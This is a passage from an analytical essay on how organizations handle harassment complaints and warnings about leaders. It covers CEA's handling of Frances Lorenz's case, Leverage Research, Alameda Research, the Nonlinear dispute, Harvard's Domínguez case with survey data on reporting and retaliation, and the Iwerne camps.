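By then, or soon afterwards, CEA had started a process that ended in Riley's resignation, hired an experienced HR manager and announced a policy on professional and personal interactions. Robinson's written apology used the words "sexual harassment", which earlier apologies had avoided. Lorenz agreed not to bring legal claims in return for compensation. CEA paid for a lawyer to advise her and agreed to leave a confidentiality clause out of the agreement, which surprised the lawyer. Lorenz credits CEA with never trying to stop her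 from writing. She also points out that she would have refused to sign an agreement with such a clause, and would then have been free to take CEA to an employment tribunal.

Several things that might have changed CEA's mind happened close together. The investigator had reached a more serious finding than the first review had, and had criticized CEA itself. Lorenz had announced that she would publish. A senior man in the community had written to Robinson expressing deep concern, and CEA faced a possible legal claim. Lorenz asked Robinson what had made the difference, but doubts she will ever get a clear answer. He had already said that the law limited what he could disclose.

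A dated record of the decision about Riley would help show whether publicity prompted it. If CEA decided to remove him before it learned of her plan, publicity could not have been the reason. If it decided after learning of the plan but before the report arrived, publicity or the risk of a lawsuit would look much more likely. If it decided after the report, the causes would be hard to separate, because the board would have read the findings knowing they might soon become public. Recruiting an HR manager usually takes more than a few weeks, so some of the changes were probably under way before that call.

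Lorenz also had help that many complainants lack. Her partner joined every call, and two friends spent hours teaching her employment law and helping her draft emails. She also had the option of working elsewhere, and is now at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. If she had given up in October 2025, the case would have ended with a finding of harassment, but Riley would have kept his job and there would have been no public account.

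### A call for reports from AI safety

On 25 October 2026 Lorenz and two others began collecting accounts of sexual harassment, workplace harassment and discrimination, mainly in AI safety. Lorenz wrote the appeal, *Discrimination in AI safety* (Lorenz, 2026), with Sarah Gokhale, a former CEA colleague, and Geetha, a doctoral student at Berkeley who supported her through the case. Gokhale says she left CEA because of how its leaders had handled the case, and that she said so in her exit interview but her feedback never reached them. If so, CEA's internal channels failed to pass on a second complaint about the same events.

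Contributors speak by phone to one of the three organizers. They must identify themselves to that organizer so that every report has a verified source, but they can stay anonymous to the other two. The organizers accept second-hand accounts only from people who witnessed the incident or have evidence of it. They share nothing without permission, except to warn someone whose safety is under imminent threat, and contributors can change their minds at any time. The organizers leave out anything people told them before the project unless those people ask to include it.

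The reports could show in detail where complaints get stuck, but not how common harassment is, because people with bad experiences are the most likely to call. Lorenz has said elsewhere that she does not know whether effective altruism is worse than comparable communities, and that she cares more about whether it meets a decent standard.

The three plan to recommend policies, publish an open letter for professionals to sign and ask funders to require minimum standards from the organizations they support. They name Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Future of Life Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They say they do not fully know each funder's existing rules but are disappointed by what they do know. Gokhale works for Coefficient Giving but is acting in a personal capacity. As of early December 2026, none of the four funders seems to have responded publicly.

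## Warnings about founders: Leverage Research, Alameda Research and Nonlinear

Frances Lorenz could appeal above CEA's managers to a board, which hired an outsider to look into the matter again. Someone worried about the founder of a small organization often has nobody to appeal to, because the founder owns the company or chose the board. They can still confront the founder, warn outsiders who might have influence, or go public. People at Leverage Research, Alameda Research and Nonlinear tried different combinations of these.

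### Leverage Research

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research, a non-profit research institute, in 2011. It had ties to effective altruism in its early years. Its members started from Anders's own theory of psychology and hoped to understand minds and societies well enough to improve the world on a very large scale.

Members worked together, many lived together, and they practised psychological techniques on one another in long conversations meant to uncover and change beliefs. This must have made complaining unusually hard. A member might live with a colleague to whom they had confided their worst fears. Anders had devised the theory as well as founded the organization, so someone who objected to how he ran it could come to see the objection as another belief to work on.

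When the group dissolved in 2019, it asked members to sign an agreement about what information they would share. Such an agreement can legitimately protect privacy, since members knew a great deal about one another's private lives. It also gives anyone with a grievance another reason to keep quiet, even if a court would not enforce it.

According to the EA Forum's reference page on Leverage Research, a former member, Zoe Curzi, published *My Experience with Leverage Research* in October 2021. She wrote that the group's psychological work had harmed her and that the effects lasted after she left. Leverage responded with an inquiry into members' experiences, published in April 2022, more than two years after the original group had disbanded. The organization accepted that some people had had very bad experiences and reported that others valued their time there. Both could easily be true. But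 an organization that investigates itself chooses the questions, and former members who distrust it have little reason to take part. The inquiry is therefore better evidence that the harm Leverage conceded happened than that no other harm did.

### Alameda Research

The managers who wanted Sam Bankman-Fried out of Alameda Research went to him first. He had started the firm in the autumn of 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA, planning to trade cryptocurrency and give half the profits to effective altruist causes. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), almost everyone who joined early was an effective altruist, and so were the first big backers. One of those backers, Jaan Tallinn, now a major AI safety funder, lent the firm $110 million worth of Ether.

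In April 2018 four executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley. In a prepared document, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They offered to buy him out and said they would resign if he stayed. He sat in silence, then left, and refused the offer the next day. The management team resigned, and about half of the firm's 30 employees left. Mac Aulay, an Australian, soon had to leave the United States because her visa depended on the job.

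A joint threat to resign is about the strongest move employees have, but Bankman-Fried could let them leave. Early executives believed they had agreed that he would own 40% of the firm, but two people told TIME that he had registered himself as the sole owner.

Mac Aulay and others also warned people outside the firm, before the confrontation and in the months after it. TIME's sources said these people included the philosophers William MacAskill, who co-founded CEA, and Nick Beckstead, as well as Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. The sources said Mac Aulay told the three men that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had taken control of the whole company despite promising otherwise, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. At least three people cautioned MacAskill personally. Bankman-Fried declined, through a lawyer, to answer TIME's questions.

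Nobody has fully explained what the three men did next. Some sources told TIME that leaders played down the concerns as typical startup squabbles or "he said-she said". In an email that TIME reviewed, one person wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the worries as "rumor". Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, was with Mac Aulay during one of her calls with MacAskill and thought he had taken Bankman-Fried's side. Bouscal is a close friend and former partner of Mac Aulay, so she was not a neutral witness. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions while an investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond.

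Bankman-Fried was on CEA's board at the time and left in 2019. CEA did not respond to TIME's questions about his departure. One person told TIME that CEA held an internal inquiry that year and that MacAskill conducted part of it. MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried since 2013, when he persuaded Bankman-Fried, then a student, to take a highly paid job and give the money away. If MacAskill did help run the inquiry, he had the same kind of conflict of interest as Julia Wise had in the Cotton-Barratt case, with far more money at stake.

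In 2022, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, set up a charitable fund with Beckstead in charge, and it gave away more than $160 million in under nine months. About $33 million went to organizations connected to MacAskill. When Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter, asked MacAskill whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill texted back "Very much so!" FTX collapsed that November. MacAskill condemned Bankman-Fried at once and said, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022), that he had not embodied the movement's morals. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year after the collapse.

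### How much the warnings could have revealed

Prosecutors said the fraud began in 2019, after the walkout. None of TIME's sources claimed to have warned of a specific crime or foreseen anything on that scale. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud.

That finding leaves open whether leaders should have trusted him. A trustee who resigned from EV US in 2023 said that the investigation had dealt mainly with the charity's legal exposure and that most of the results stayed private. She thought leaders had ignored warning signs, and she called for an outside inquiry with public findings. People involved in the response gave several reasons why there had been none. Lawyers were advising everyone not to talk about FTX, old promises of confidentiality covered some meetings, a court might demand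 whatever an investigator collected, and the Charity Commission's own inquiry was still open. These are real difficulties, but the lack of an outside inquiry also benefited anyone who would have looked bad in its findings.

An early Alameda employee who quit in 2018 disputed parts of TIME's account in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* (2023). One of TIME's sources had said that Bankman-Fried threatened to destroy critics. The employee wrote that Bankman-Fried had not minded when they openly advised job candidates not to join. Their severance agreement did not forbid criticism, and Alameda paid them cash for equity that was not yet in writing. The employee still thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive and agreed that the company's accounting was poor. Bankman-Fried may have treated people differently depending on how much of a threat they posed.

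Some effective altruists asked why a charity should have spotted what FTX's professional investors missed. A charity had much more reason than those investors to care about Bankman-Fried's character. An investor can lose only the money invested, whether a company fails through fraud or honestly, so a large enough potential return may justify accepting a fair chance of fraud. A movement that vouches for a donor also risks its reputation and other people's trust.

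Members also disagreed about whether the warnings were just rumours. One argued that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud, and that no bank would rely on executives happening to hear them. Another replied that former colleagues had described serious dishonesty they had seen firsthand. I think both are right. The warnings could not have shown that Bankman-Fried was stealing from customers, but they were reason enough to examine his accounts before taking his money or vouching for him. The former employee would go further and have charities check large donors routinely, so that nobody would have to decide whether an old friend deserved suspicion.

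### Nonlinear: from private references to a public post

Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz, who were a couple, founded Nonlinear, a small AI safety incubator, in 2021. They lived with Spartz's brother Drew, moving between rented homes in different countries. Emerson Spartz paid for most of the work himself, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn also backs, added $599,000 in 2022. Two workers, known in published accounts as Alice and Chloe, joined the household for part of 2021 and 2022. Nonlinear had no HR department for them to go to, and Chloe herself was the operations manager.

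After leaving Nonlinear in mid-2022, both women told people in effective altruism about their time there. *Effective Aspersions* (2023), a critique of how the community handled the case by the pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains, reconstructs the events. The women spoke to CEA but asked it not to tell Nonlinear, and they were unwilling to write publicly. CEA did not invite Nonlinear to present at its conferences. An anonymous post in November 2022 repeated the allegations in vague terms. By then Nonlinear was losing opportunities because of the warnings, but it had no detailed allegations to answer.

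Ben Pace managed the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace run by the team behind LessWrong. In early 2023 Woods and Drew Spartz asked to visit, and he checked references. Most were good, but one person said former employees felt exploited and were afraid to come forward. Pace allowed the visit because he thought banning people on vague, anonymous reports would be easy to abuse. On the first day someone else in the office gave him a similar warning. When he raised it with Woods over lunch, she told him repeatedly not to trust Alice. She also said she expected an understanding with employees that neither side would say bad things about the other.

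Pace began to investigate, and in September 2023 he published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (Pace, 2023). He had interviewed 10 to 15 people who had dealt with the founders. He was 85% confident that Alice and Chloe had been more dependent on their employers, financially, socially and legally, than staff at any other organization he knew of in the field, except some at FTX. He was also 85% confident that the two had credible reason to fear retaliation. One person told him that Spartz had talked of hiring someone to stalk an opponent. Spartz denied it and said he had probably been describing what other people might do.

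Pace also quoted an email in which Woods pressed Alice for a decision. Woods wrote that other people were busy saving the world and "we can't let our issues hold them back from doing ...". The founders later gave a similar reason for deciding not to sue over the post, saying a lawsuit would make an AI catastrophe more likely.

Nonlinear replied in December 2023 with *Nonlinear's Evidence*, a rebuttal with an appendix of about 200 pages. Several of the main claims remain disputed.

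| What Pace reported | Nonlinear's answer | What stayed in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Chloe expected pay worth about $75,000 a year and received $1,000 a month plus living costs | A written contract and recorded interviews set out those terms, which it valued at about $70,000 | What the founders had led her to expect. Both sides agree on the $1,000 |
| The workers could not live apart from the founders | Alice lived and worked elsewhere for two of her four months | Whether the founders refused requests for separate housing |
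| Woods asked Alice to bring illegal drugs across a border | She asked for antibiotics and ADHD medicine from a pharmacy, and dropped it on learning that they needed a prescription | Whether the request included recreational drugs |
| The founders pushed Chloe to drive without a licence | She enjoyed driving, and they would have paid for taxis | How much pressure she felt. Both sides agree that she drove unlicensed |
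| Nobody would fetch vegan food for Alice when she was ill | They bought some and had more in the house | Whether Alice received the food they say they bought |
| Woods threatened Alice's career for speaking out | Woods warned that she would defend herself if Alice kept spreading falsehoods | Whether what Alice was saying was false |

The dispute over drugs shows how hard it is to establish what happened. *Effective Aspersions* treats Nonlinear's version as settled, but Pace's summary of the founders' side, written after his call with them, included a request for "productivity-related and recreational drugs". Spartz called this a "Good summary!" Nonlinear objects that Pace left out the rest of Spartz's message, which said that some points needed clarification and that the draft contained dozens of false claims. The objection to the quotation is fair, but it does not explain why the summary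 mentioned recreational drugs.

Nonlinear has a stronger case on pay, because a written contract is better evidence than a memory of a conversation, and Pace could have asked to see it. But Chloe wrote in a comment on the post that the trouble had never really been the contract or the amount. She said the founders kept setting her impossible tasks and told her that a clever enough person would manage them. Nonlinear answered that the job advertisement had asked for someone who liked hard problems.

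Pace was sceptical of the rebuttal. He commented that it often misdescribed what he had written and quoted words he had never used. Nonlinear had said in the appendix that some of its quotation marks enclosed paraphrases. Pace promised to investigate two or three of the most serious contradictions and publish the results, but does not seem to have done so.

### The week Nonlinear asked for

Pace spoke to all three founders for about three hours, some 60 hours before he planned to publish. They told him that much of his information was false and asked for a week to gather evidence. He and his colleague Oliver Habryka refused. Woods later complained that the call had covered only some of the accusations, and that the full draft reached them on the day of publication, while they were travelling.

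The day before publication, Spencer Greenberg, a longtime member of the community, read a draft and warned that parts of it were wrong. Pace made some corrections. Two hours before publication, Greenberg sent messages that contradicted another claim, but the team decided it was too late to change it. Meanwhile, Nonlinear threatened to sue for defamation unless it got the week it had asked for.

Habryka saw the threat as intimidation and a reason to publish immediately. Some readers agreed, since wealthy people often use the cost of a lawsuit to silence critics who are telling the truth. Others thought that a post capable of ruining an organization was at least as hostile as a threat to sue over it. Both arguments have force, but neither helps determine whether the claims were accurate, which was the purpose of the week.

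Pace's better reason for refusing was to protect his sources. He later acknowledged that he had tilted the process against Nonlinear because he believed his sources faced a credible threat of retaliation. He said that if that fear was groundless, he had made a fairly serious mistake. But Woods had talked to him about both women in March, so a week's delay would not have revealed who was complaining, though it might have given the founders time to pressure the women.

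Waiting can also keep a post from being published. In late 2021, a blogger sent Leverage a draft about the organization. Its staff pointed out errors and omissions, which the blogger gratefully fixed. But the emails grew to more than 10,000 words over three weeks, and the blogger ran out of time and motivation and put the post aside for months. In Nonlinear's case, a fixed deadline would have addressed this risk. Pace could have given the founders seven days, promised to read whatever they sent, and published on the eighth. Pace was wrong to refuse them that week after six months of work.

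### Public posts as a reporting channel

Despite its faults, the post reached people whom no institution covered. CEA could keep Nonlinear away from its own events but had no authority over how it treated staff. Replying to Pace's criticism of the Community Health team, Chana Messinger wrote that "we don't see pursuing justice as our mission". She said the team rarely publishes its findings, largely because doing so takes time, and sometimes cannot share its view because people have asked for confidentiality. Pace objected that under such secrecy, people often do not know what they are accused of or why they are being punished. His post at least gave Nonlinear specific claims to answer.

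It also prompted other witnesses to come forward. One who had spent time with both sides confirmed that the founders did not reliably remember or keep agreements about money and roles, though this person had settled such problems without much difficulty. The commenter also praised some of Nonlinear's work.

However, a public post has no agreed standard of proof. Pace told readers that he had gone looking for negative information. He asked them to estimate how bad the findings of such a search would normally be, and to change their minds only to the extent that his were better or worse. The reasoning is sound but hard to apply, because hardly anyone has seen the results of a six-month search for negative information about an ordinary small charity. Nonlinear made a similar point when it said that only 2 of its 21 employees had complained, and that about half of all workers feel undervalued.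 Habryka replied that Nonlinear had never had 21 employees at once. By Pace's count, only two employees had lived with the founders and both complained, which is more telling than the 2 out of 21.

Paying sources makes their evidence harder to judge. After publishing, Pace gave Alice and Chloe $5,000 each of his own money for their courage and the dozens of hours they had spent helping him. Nonlinear argued that the payments would make it difficult for him to admit he was wrong. He disclosed them, so readers could take them into account. A fee for their time, agreed at the start and due whether or not he published, would have raised fewer doubts.

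The accused can suffer badly whether or not the charges are true. Woods wrote that she could not sleep or eat, and that her hands shook too much to type replies. Her rebuttal appeared three months after the post, and by then many readers had made up their minds. The dispute was also hard on the sources, because Nonlinear defended itself partly by publishing personal information about Alice. Alice could not answer in detail without making herself easier to identify. Anonymity gives sources some protection from retaliation, but disputes over their credibility soon turn to their private lives.

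Few people have the time to do this work. Pace first estimated that his investigation took 100 to 200 hours, and later 320. Habryka thought their office had spent about 1,000 hours in all, roughly half a working year for one person. The Community Health team hears around 20 complaints a year. Spending 320 hours on each would take 6,400 hours a year, more than three people working full time. *Effective Aspersions* argues that even 1,000 hours could do little to test accounts of events that only five people had seen, when three of the five got so little chance to reply. Pace did speak to Woods in March, but he had not yet heard the details he would later need to ask her about.

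Pace announced afterwards that he would not investigate Nonlinear further. He suspected that effective altruism had more such cases, but said that uncovering them was not his job. One reader proposed a volunteer court to take over this work, and others warned that the people it was meant to restrain would try to capture it. As a simpler improvement, anyone planning such a post could ask a colleague, before setting a publication date, to spend a few days looking only for evidence that the accused are right. Here, the colleague could have started by asking to see Chloe's contract.

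## An academic department: Harvard Government and Jorge Domínguez

Alice and Chloe had no HR department to complain to at Nonlinear. But when Terry Karl, who taught in Harvard's Government Department in the early 1980s, complained about a professor, Jorge Domínguez, a dean investigated, upheld her complaint and punished him. Domínguez later became a vice provost of the university. In 2018 journalists reported allegations that he had harassed at least 18 women between 1979 and 2015.

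The most detailed account of what went wrong is Harvard University's *Report of the External Review Committee to Review Sexual Harassment* (2021). Harvard's president chose three professors from other universities to write it and gave them access to confidential files. They interviewed students, professors, administrators and four women who had spoken to the press. The president asked them to explain the university's failures without reinvestigating the allegations, so they wrote at length about procedure but little about what Domínguez did.

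### A finding that few people saw

Karl did not yet have tenure, and Domínguez was a senior scholar in her field. By her account, he once told her, while making an advance, that he would be the next department chair and would review the book she was writing (Tom Bartlett and Nell Gluckman, *She Left Harvard. He Got to Stay*, *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, 2018).

In August 1983, after Karl complained, the dean, Henry Rosovsky, found that Domínguez had committed serious sexual harassment and abused his authority. Rosovsky told the department chair to keep Domínguez out of administrative posts for at least three years and barred him from any decision about Karl's career. If Domínguez reoffended, Rosovsky would recommend dismissing him.

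However, Rosovsky put all this in a confidential letter, as was Harvard's practice. Two years later, while the ban was still in force, the department made Domínguez chair of its Special Appointments Committee. Karl left for Stanford the same year. She said it was hard to keep dealing with him at Harvard even though the harassment had stopped.

Domínguez ran Harvard's Weatherhead Center for International Affairs from 1995 to 2006, chaired another Harvard research centre from 2004 and was vice provost for international affairs from 2006 to 2015. The dean who gave him the Weatherhead post had died by the time of the review, and the committee could not establish that anyone involved in that appointment had known of the 1983 finding. The leaders who appointed him in 2004 and 2006 knew of it, but recalled checking for later misconduct and finding none. They decided that he had reformed and should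 not suffer further for an old offence.

That is a reasonable principle, but his personnel file also contained a 1989 letter about an undergraduate's complaint. If true, the complaint could have triggered the dismissal that Rosovsky had threatened. Harvard had supported the student, but the committee found no sign that anyone had followed up on the complaint. The leaders who later promoted Domínguez did not know about it, though they could have found it by reading his file.

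### The week after the first article

The *Chronicle* published its first article on 27 February 2018 and a second on 4 March. Harvard put Domínguez on leave the same day the second appeared. The next day an official filed a formal complaint against him under the university's procedures for Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. On 6 March he announced his retirement in an email to colleagues, writing, "It has been a privilege to serve the university" (Bartlett and Gluckman, 2018, *Harvard Professor Will Retire After Chronicle Investigation Revealed Harassment Allegations*).

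Harvard finished its investigation anyway. In 2019 it found that Domínguez had "engaged in unwelcome sexual conduct toward several individuals" over nearly four decades. It took away his emeritus title and barred him from campus, as WBUR (2019) reported. In March 2021 the department's professors apologized to Karl and others for failing to respond effectively to complaints or object to his rise, according to Harvard Magazine (2021).

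Harvard had held some of the evidence for decades, but it acted within a week of the first article. Its 1983 inquiry had dealt mainly with one woman's complaint. In both this case and the Cotton-Barratt case, the institution investigated the wider pattern only after a journalist had written about the man. Neither case shows that publicity produces accurate findings.

### Why nobody else complained formally

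Harvard received no other formal complaint about Domínguez between 1983 and 2018, although some members of the department knew about his behaviour. The committee thought the main reason was that junior people depended on senior professors, who were close to one another and protective. Junior people feared that annoying one of them could end a career. One woman did not tell her own mentor, who lacked tenure, because she trusted him to take her side and expected him to suffer for it.

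Another student described her experience to a harassment counsellor without naming Domínguez or the department. The counsellor said that if she named the department, it would be possible to guess who the man was. The student took this to mean that Harvard knew about several senior professors and had done nothing, and she did not file a complaint. The counsellor may only have meant to warn her that anonymity had limits.

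Secrecy about the 1983 penalty made this worse. News of the finding spread quickly despite the confidentiality, but news of the punishment did not, and many of the people the committee interviewed decades later believed there had been none. The rumours therefore gave people reason to fear Domínguez but not to think that reporting him would work. One student said that learning about his past only through "secret whisper networks" had suggested to her that the staff knew and did not care. Either complete secrecy or a short announcement of the finding and the penalty would have been less discouraging.

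Others distrusted the complaint procedure. A woman who considered complaining in 2012 worried about confidentiality and reprisals, and another found the process "clunky" and "intimidating" in 2015. Some feared that Harvard would punish Domínguez too severely. One said, "I didn't want him to be fired, I just wanted the behavior ..."

The committee also blamed the faculty's shortage of women, but the evidence for this is weaker. Women's share of the department's professors rose from 9% in 1980 to 31% in 2019, with no apparent effect on Domínguez's behaviour.

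Outside experts had visited the department every few years since the 1970s and repeatedly described it as unusually hierarchical. The committee read 15 of their reports. The visitors could only advise, so they did not provide third-party oversight, and the department remained hierarchical.

### Records and past offenders

Harvard also kept no complete record of the complaints about Domínguez. In 2015 three women in its fundraising office told their supervisor and the Title IX officer that he had made them uncomfortable. The Title IX office limited their contact with him, and they chose not to file a formal complaint. Harvard did not add their reports to his personnel file or send the Title IX office the earlier complaints in that file. Officials did not record some other complaints at all.

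Since 2017 Harvard has let people make anonymous disclosures that do not start an investigation. If several name the same person, a coordinator can step in informally, which is a simpler version of matching complaints by computer. But nobody may consult these disclosures when deciding on an appointment. This protects people from unproven accusations, but a dean considering someone like Domínguez for promotion could still be unaware of the disclosures.

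As a sensible compromise, the committee proposed that once Harvard has found that someone committed harassment, any later complaint should trigger a full investigation, even if the complainant does not want to file formally. The 1989 letter would have met that test. People accused for the first time would keep the existing protections. A small organization could easily adopt the same rule.

### The wider evidence on universities

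Vicki Magley, a member of the Harvard committee, had also helped write the National Academies' *Sexual Harassment of Women* (2018), a review of harassment in American science, engineering and medicine, so the two documents, which agree on a good deal, are not fully independent. According to AERA's *National Academies’ Report Calls on Academic Institutions to Overhaul Campus Culture* (2018), a summary from an association of education researchers, the National Academies study drew on decades of research, a meta-analysis of surveys and 40 interviews with women who had experienced harassment.

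In one of its surveys, covering the University of Texas System, about 20% of female science students and over 40% of female medical students had experienced sexual harassment by faculty or staff. These figures include gender harassment, which is insulting or demeaning treatment of people because of their sex and is much more common than sexual advances or coercion.

The study's main finding is that harassment is most common where people think the organization tolerates it. They expect that complaining would be risky, that nobody would take them seriously and that nothing would happen to the offender. Some of this relationship could run the other way, because people who are harassed and then ignored form a low opinion of their institution. *Sexual harassment at medical schools* (Vogt, Förstel and Drossard, 2026), a survey of German medical students, found that 82% of those who had experienced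 harassment had seen no consistent action against it at their school, compared with 49% of all respondents. Tolerance probably encourages harassment, but surveys taken at a single moment cannot show how much.

The National Academies listed four features of academic life that silence people: dependence on advisers, a reward system that ignores the damage harassment does to someone's work, a "macho" culture in some fields, and informal networks that spread rumours and accusations. They added that people are most afraid to speak up when power is concentrated in one person, such as a star who attracts research money.

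### How often people report

Estimates of formal reporting vary widely, partly because researchers define it differently.

| Source | Who answered | Share of those harassed who reported |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Employees in general, from research published in 2008 | 25% |
| National Academies | University faculty and staff, from a 1997 study | 6% |
| National Academies | Graduate students, from a 2016 study | 6.4% |
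| National Academies | University of Texas students, 2016 | 2.2% |
| Michigan survey | Medical school faculty and trainees, 2018 | 10.7% |
| Lund survey | University employees, 2019 | 17.3% |
| Lund survey | University students, 2019 | 4.0% |
| Vogt and colleagues | German medical students, 2024 | 12.7% |

The Michigan figure comes from Vargas, Cortina and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Reporting of Identity-Based Harassment at an Academic Medical Center*. They invited 4,545 people to take a survey about "civility and respect" and got 1,288 usable replies. They counted anyone who had experienced even one listed behaviour in the past year, and 84% had, so many of the people who did not report may have had little they wanted to report.

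Severity does not explain all the silence, though. Östergren, Canivet and colleagues surveyed everyone at Lund University in Sweden for *What determines the 'culture of silence'?* (2025), and about a third replied. Of the 148 students who had experienced attempted or completed rape, only 12 had reported any harassment to the university. The survey did not count reports to the police, and much of the harassment students described took place in their social lives, where the university's responsibility is less clear.

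These rates are relevant to the decision to promote Domínguez. Suppose a man harasses ten people and each has a 6% chance of reporting him, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports him is then 54% (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54). If each person had a 25% chance of reporting him, that chance would fall to 6%. A record without complaints is therefore good evidence of reform only where people usually report harassment, and in the Government Department they usually did not.

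### Retaliation

Vargas and colleagues also asked people who had made reports what happened next. Of the 110 who answered the questions on retaliation, 28% said they had experienced some, such as an unfair evaluation. The rate was 22% among women and 44% among men, but only 32 men answered. About four in five had also received some helpful response, which could be as little as feeling listened to, so an institution can evidently support someone and still let others punish them for the same complaint.

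Other estimates are higher. A 2003 study cited by ThinkProgress found that three-quarters of employees who spoke out about mistreatment faced retaliation, but mistreatment is a broader category than harassment. In research summarized by HR Dive, 68% of people who alleged sexual harassment in American legal claims also alleged retaliation. People who have lost their jobs have more reason to file a legal claim, so this sample probably overstates the risk for someone who speaks to a manager. The Michigan figure is the best guide to a research institution, despite the small numbers, and a risk of around one in four is high enough to deter someone who needs a reference.

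The National Academies also cite a survey of 1,167 federal employees in which those of lower rank suffered more retaliation. In the Academies' interviews, when women told a supervisor or dean about harassment, the most common responses were to play the matter down, discourage a report or suggest that they work it out with the harasser. This suggests that open reprisals are not the usual response.

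### What recent research adds

Most universities now have the reporting offices that earlier critics wanted. Vogt and colleagues compared answers from 5,681 German medical students with information from the medical schools about their services. They found no relationship between how accessible a school's reporting service was and whether students used it. The model included only 470 students, so it could have missed a modest effect. The 5,681 students were volunteers and made up about 6% of Germany's medical students.

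Of those who had stayed silent, 72% had been unsure how to classify what happened, 62% expected no consequences, and 44% feared personal repercussions. *Promoting a social equity approach to sexual harassment prevention across higher education* draws on surveys in which the most common barrier was also doubt about what was serious enough to report. In the invented fellowship case, Mara stays silent because she thinks what happened to her is normal. Someone like her needs to be told beforehand what a mentor may not do, and protection from retaliation would not help her.

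The Lund results complicate the committee's explanation that dependence silences people. Östergren and colleagues found that 21% of employees harassed by someone with power over them had reported it, compared with 8% when neither had power over the other. Misconduct by a superior may be more serious, or easier to recognize as the employer's business. Dependence can still deter people from reporting, but it does not always outweigh these other reasons to report.

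International students at Lund were twice as likely to report as others (7.2% against 3.6%). Östergren and colleagues suggest that local students report less because they expect to spend their careers among the same people, especially in a country as small as Sweden. This is speculation, as they acknowledge, and the two groups may differ in other ways. If they are right, wanting to stay in a small field, as many people in AI safety do, discourages reporting even when nobody involved is the complainant's boss.

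### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

Academics depend on a few specialists to judge their work, write references and review their books, much as newcomers to AI safety depend on a mentor's reference and, often, on Coefficient Giving's money. Karl could move to Stanford and stay in political science, but when someone leaves an AI safety organization, the same foundation may also fund the next one they join.

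The National Academies recommended that several people advise each student and that departments provide the funding, so that no single professor controls a student's career. Some AI safety fellowships already pay fellows directly, which keeps a mentor from cutting off their income. These fellowships could also give each fellow a second mentor who knows the fellow's work well enough to write a reference.

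Small nonprofits have no equivalent of tenure. Rosovsky could not dismiss Domínguez himself and would have had to recommend dismissal to Harvard's governing board. A nonprofit's director can remove an employee much faster, though the employee may then join another organization that knows nothing about the case. Tenure also protected the professors who could have spoken up, yet the committee found that nobody had stepped forward to stop Domínguez. Secure contracts alone would probably not persuade AI safety researchers to report their friends.

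Federal law gives a university duties that a small nonprofit may not have. Title IX applies to education programmes that receive federal money, and the main federal law on workplace discrimination covers only employers with at least 15 staff. California's harassment law covers smaller employers too, so a tiny organization in Berkeley is not exempt. Harvard had a practical advantage in 2018 because an official could file the complaint without waiting for one of the women to do so. Few small nonprofits have anyone with that job. However, the National Academies argue that court rulings have encouraged universities to write policies that limit their liability without preventing harassment.

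Harvard's large administration helped Karl because Rosovsky was outside her department and could punish Domínguez without losing a close colleague. But it also scattered the evidence across offices whose staff changed. By contrast, Julia Wise knew about every complaint in the Cotton-Barratt case but had too few people checking her decisions. A small nonprofit cannot afford its own dean, but several could jointly pay an outside investigator, whom no single nonprofit could dismiss, to keep their records and to open cases.

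## Two religious movements: the Iwerne camps and L'Arche

Mark Ruston, a clergyman in Cambridge, wrote a confidential report on John Smyth, a prominent barrister who had been beating boys and young men he met through Christian work. This was a year before Harvard's dean set out his finding against Jorge Domínguez in a confidential letter. Unlike the dean, who could punish a professor, Ruston and the seven men who received his report had no power to punish Smyth. They chose not to tell the police, who had that power.

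L'Arche, a Catholic network of communities for people with intellectual disabilities, failed in a different way. Hardly anyone knew about the founder's misconduct, because the women involved found it so hard to speak and others struggled to believe them.

### The Iwerne camps

The clergyman Eric Nash started the Iwerne camps in 1933 for boys from about 30 of England's leading private schools. He wanted to deepen their evangelical faith and prepare them for high office in the Church of England and public life. The camps took their name from Iwerne Minster, the Dorset village where they met from the early 1940s.

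The fullest account of what happened there is Keith Makin's *Independent Learning Lessons Review* (2024). The Church's Archbishops' Council commissioned it from Makin, a former director of social services. It describes a movement in which the same few people held most of the posts. Scripture Union, a charity, employed the men who ran the camps, but the Iwerne Trust raised the money for their salaries. Smyth chaired the trust from the mid-1970s, was a trustee of Scripture Union and volunteered as a camp leader.

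The camps sensibly required leaders to talk to boys in view of others and barred them from meeting boys one to one. Smyth got round these rules by inviting boys from Winchester College to his house nearby and taking them sailing and skiing. He presented the beatings as a spiritual discipline. In early 1981 somebody sent a postcard to David Fletcher, who ran the camps, warning him about Smyth and "the shed", where many of the beatings took place. Makin found no evidence that anyone followed it up.

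### The report of 1982

In January 1982 one of the victims wrote to Fletcher under a false name, threatening to tell the police and the press if the beatings continued. Nothing seemed to happen, and a week later he tried to kill himself. Another victim then went to Ruston, who spoke to 13 young men in about three weeks. Ruston concluded that the beatings were "technically all criminal offences" and sent out his report on 6 March. Ruston and the seven men who received it all had links to the camps, and six of the eight were ordained. One recipient, Roger Combes, says he handed the report back unread. Makin thinks Combes very probably knew how serious the beatings were.

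Up to this point the group had done better than most institutions. Ruston believed the young men, established the main facts quickly and put them in writing. Ten days later, several members met at a London club to decide what to do. The agenda was based on the assumption that Smyth still had a future with them, and Makin found no mention of the victims' welfare. They asked Smyth to leave the camps, see a psychiatrist and stay away from young men. One member, John Eddison, called these terms the "price of our silence".

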